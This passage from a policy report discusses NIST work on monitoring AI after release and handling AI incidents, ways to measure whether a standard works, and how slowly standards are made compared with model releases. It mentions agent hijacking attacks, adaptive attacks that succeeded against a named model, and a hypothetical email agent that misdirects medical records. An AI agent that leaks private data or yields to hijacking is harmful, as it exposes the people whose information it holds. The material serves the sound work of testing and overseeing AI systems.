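Standards and purchasing tests also need information from real use, since testers can't foresee everything that will go wrong. NIST AI 800-4, a NIST report from early 2026, describes current practices and open problems in monitoring AI after release. It draws on workshops with practitioners and a review of published research.

Incidents are harder to learn from if nobody agrees on what counts as one. Suppose an email agent misunderstands a request and sends a customer's medical records to the wrong person. Nobody broke in or stole a password, and the agent had permission to use the records and the email account. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft told CAISI that existing federal rules and guidelines on security incidents don't fit such cases.

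NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, companies and universities. Its report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621), came out that November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so it would include the misdirected medical records. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its guide to responding to security incidents. It also wants to clarify who is responsible for what when one company develops a model, another builds a product on it and a third uses the product.

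Responsibility is a practical problem in the medical records case. The hospital using the agent sees the complaint, the software company has the records of what the agent did, and the developer knows whether the model has made similar mistakes elsewhere. If they don't share this information, each may treat the incident as an isolated error. Future work on evidence and information sharing could help, but the report doesn't require anyone to report incidents.

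The workshop took place two months before the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. In October 2026, NIST published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation.

### How to tell whether a standard worked

Standards organizations can easily count the documents they publish, but most don't track what happens afterward. Julia Lane, an economist at New York University, proposed a way to do so in her 2026 report for NIST, which doesn't necessarily represent the agency's views. She starts with a *theory of change*, an explanation of how a piece of work is supposed to lead to its goal. For a standard on testing agents, it might look like this:

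| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Experts' time, and research on hijacking |
| Activities | Committee meetings, drafting and votes |
| Output | The published standard |
| Outcome | Companies use it and find more flaws before release |
| Goal | Agents do less harm, and people have good reason to trust them |

A standard can fail because companies never use it, or because they use it and find no additional flaws. Adoption is hard to measure, but Lane suggests looking at downloads, citations, surveys and whether companies' published documents match the standard. None of these is conclusive. Someone can download a standard and never read it, for example. "If you just ask for standards, you're going to get a lot of standards," she told GovCIO Media & Research for its article *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, adding that this doesn't mean anyone will adopt them.

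An evaluator also needs a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the standard. Suppose companies that adopt the standard go from an average of 20 hijacked agents a year to 12. If similar companies that don't adopt it go from 20 to 15 over the same period, perhaps because models have become more secure, the standard prevented only about three a year, not eight. If the non-adopters instead go from 20 to 30 because attacks have become more common, it prevented about 18.

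The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the standard, though they may differ at the start. Companies that adopt the standard may also keep better records and notice hijackings they would previously have missed, so a standard that worked could appear to make things worse. An evaluator could reduce this problem by running the same test attacks on both groups' agents instead of relying on the incidents they report.

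Lane recommends collecting data before a standard takes effect. There is still time to do this for the TEVV draft, because NIST hasn't finished it. Someone could record now how companies in a sample test their agents and how many flaws outside testers can find in those agents. This would cost money, and the final benefits could take years to appear. In agricultural research, which Lane uses as a comparison, investments most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off, although she thinks results in AI might come sooner.

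Very little research can guide such a study. Lane found that most work on the effects of standards is descriptive, and that research on standards for new technologies such as AI is even scarcer. The case for AI standards therefore depends mostly on experience in other fields and on plausible reasoning.

### Slow standards and fast models

A standard for AI may be out of date before anyone can use it. NIST took 16 months to go from announcing its Zero Drafts project to producing its first full draft. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Even if starting from a zero draft halved the ISO time, drafting and approval together would take about three years. Models change much faster. In June 2026, a Chinese company gave away a model that could hack about as well as an American one from four months earlier.

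The objection is strongest against standards that name particular attacks, questions or scores. If a committee had written the best-known hijacking attacks of 2024 into a standard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have looked fairly secure, but US AISI's new attacks would still have succeeded against the model. An outdated standard could be worse than none, because a buyer might trust the certificate and skip a newer test.

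Rules about how to test and report last longer because evaluators of new models will still need to state how many times they tried an attack, which safeguards were on and whether the attacker could adapt. Agencies also have to consider how far a standard sets performance criteria instead of prescribing a design. Performance criteria suit a fast-moving field. A requirement that an agent not pay more than $100 without approval can outlast several generations of models, while a requirement that the developer use a particular filter may not.

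This is a good argument for the general framework that NIST has chosen for its TEVV draft, but someone still has to supply new attacks and harder questions. NIST can put these into guidelines and tests that it updates much more often, and a standard could require companies to use the current version. The standards committee would then give up some control, and companies would have to meet a requirement that changes after they agree to it. They might accept this more readily if NIST published each change in advance and gave them a fixed time to adapt, although attackers could strike before the deadline.
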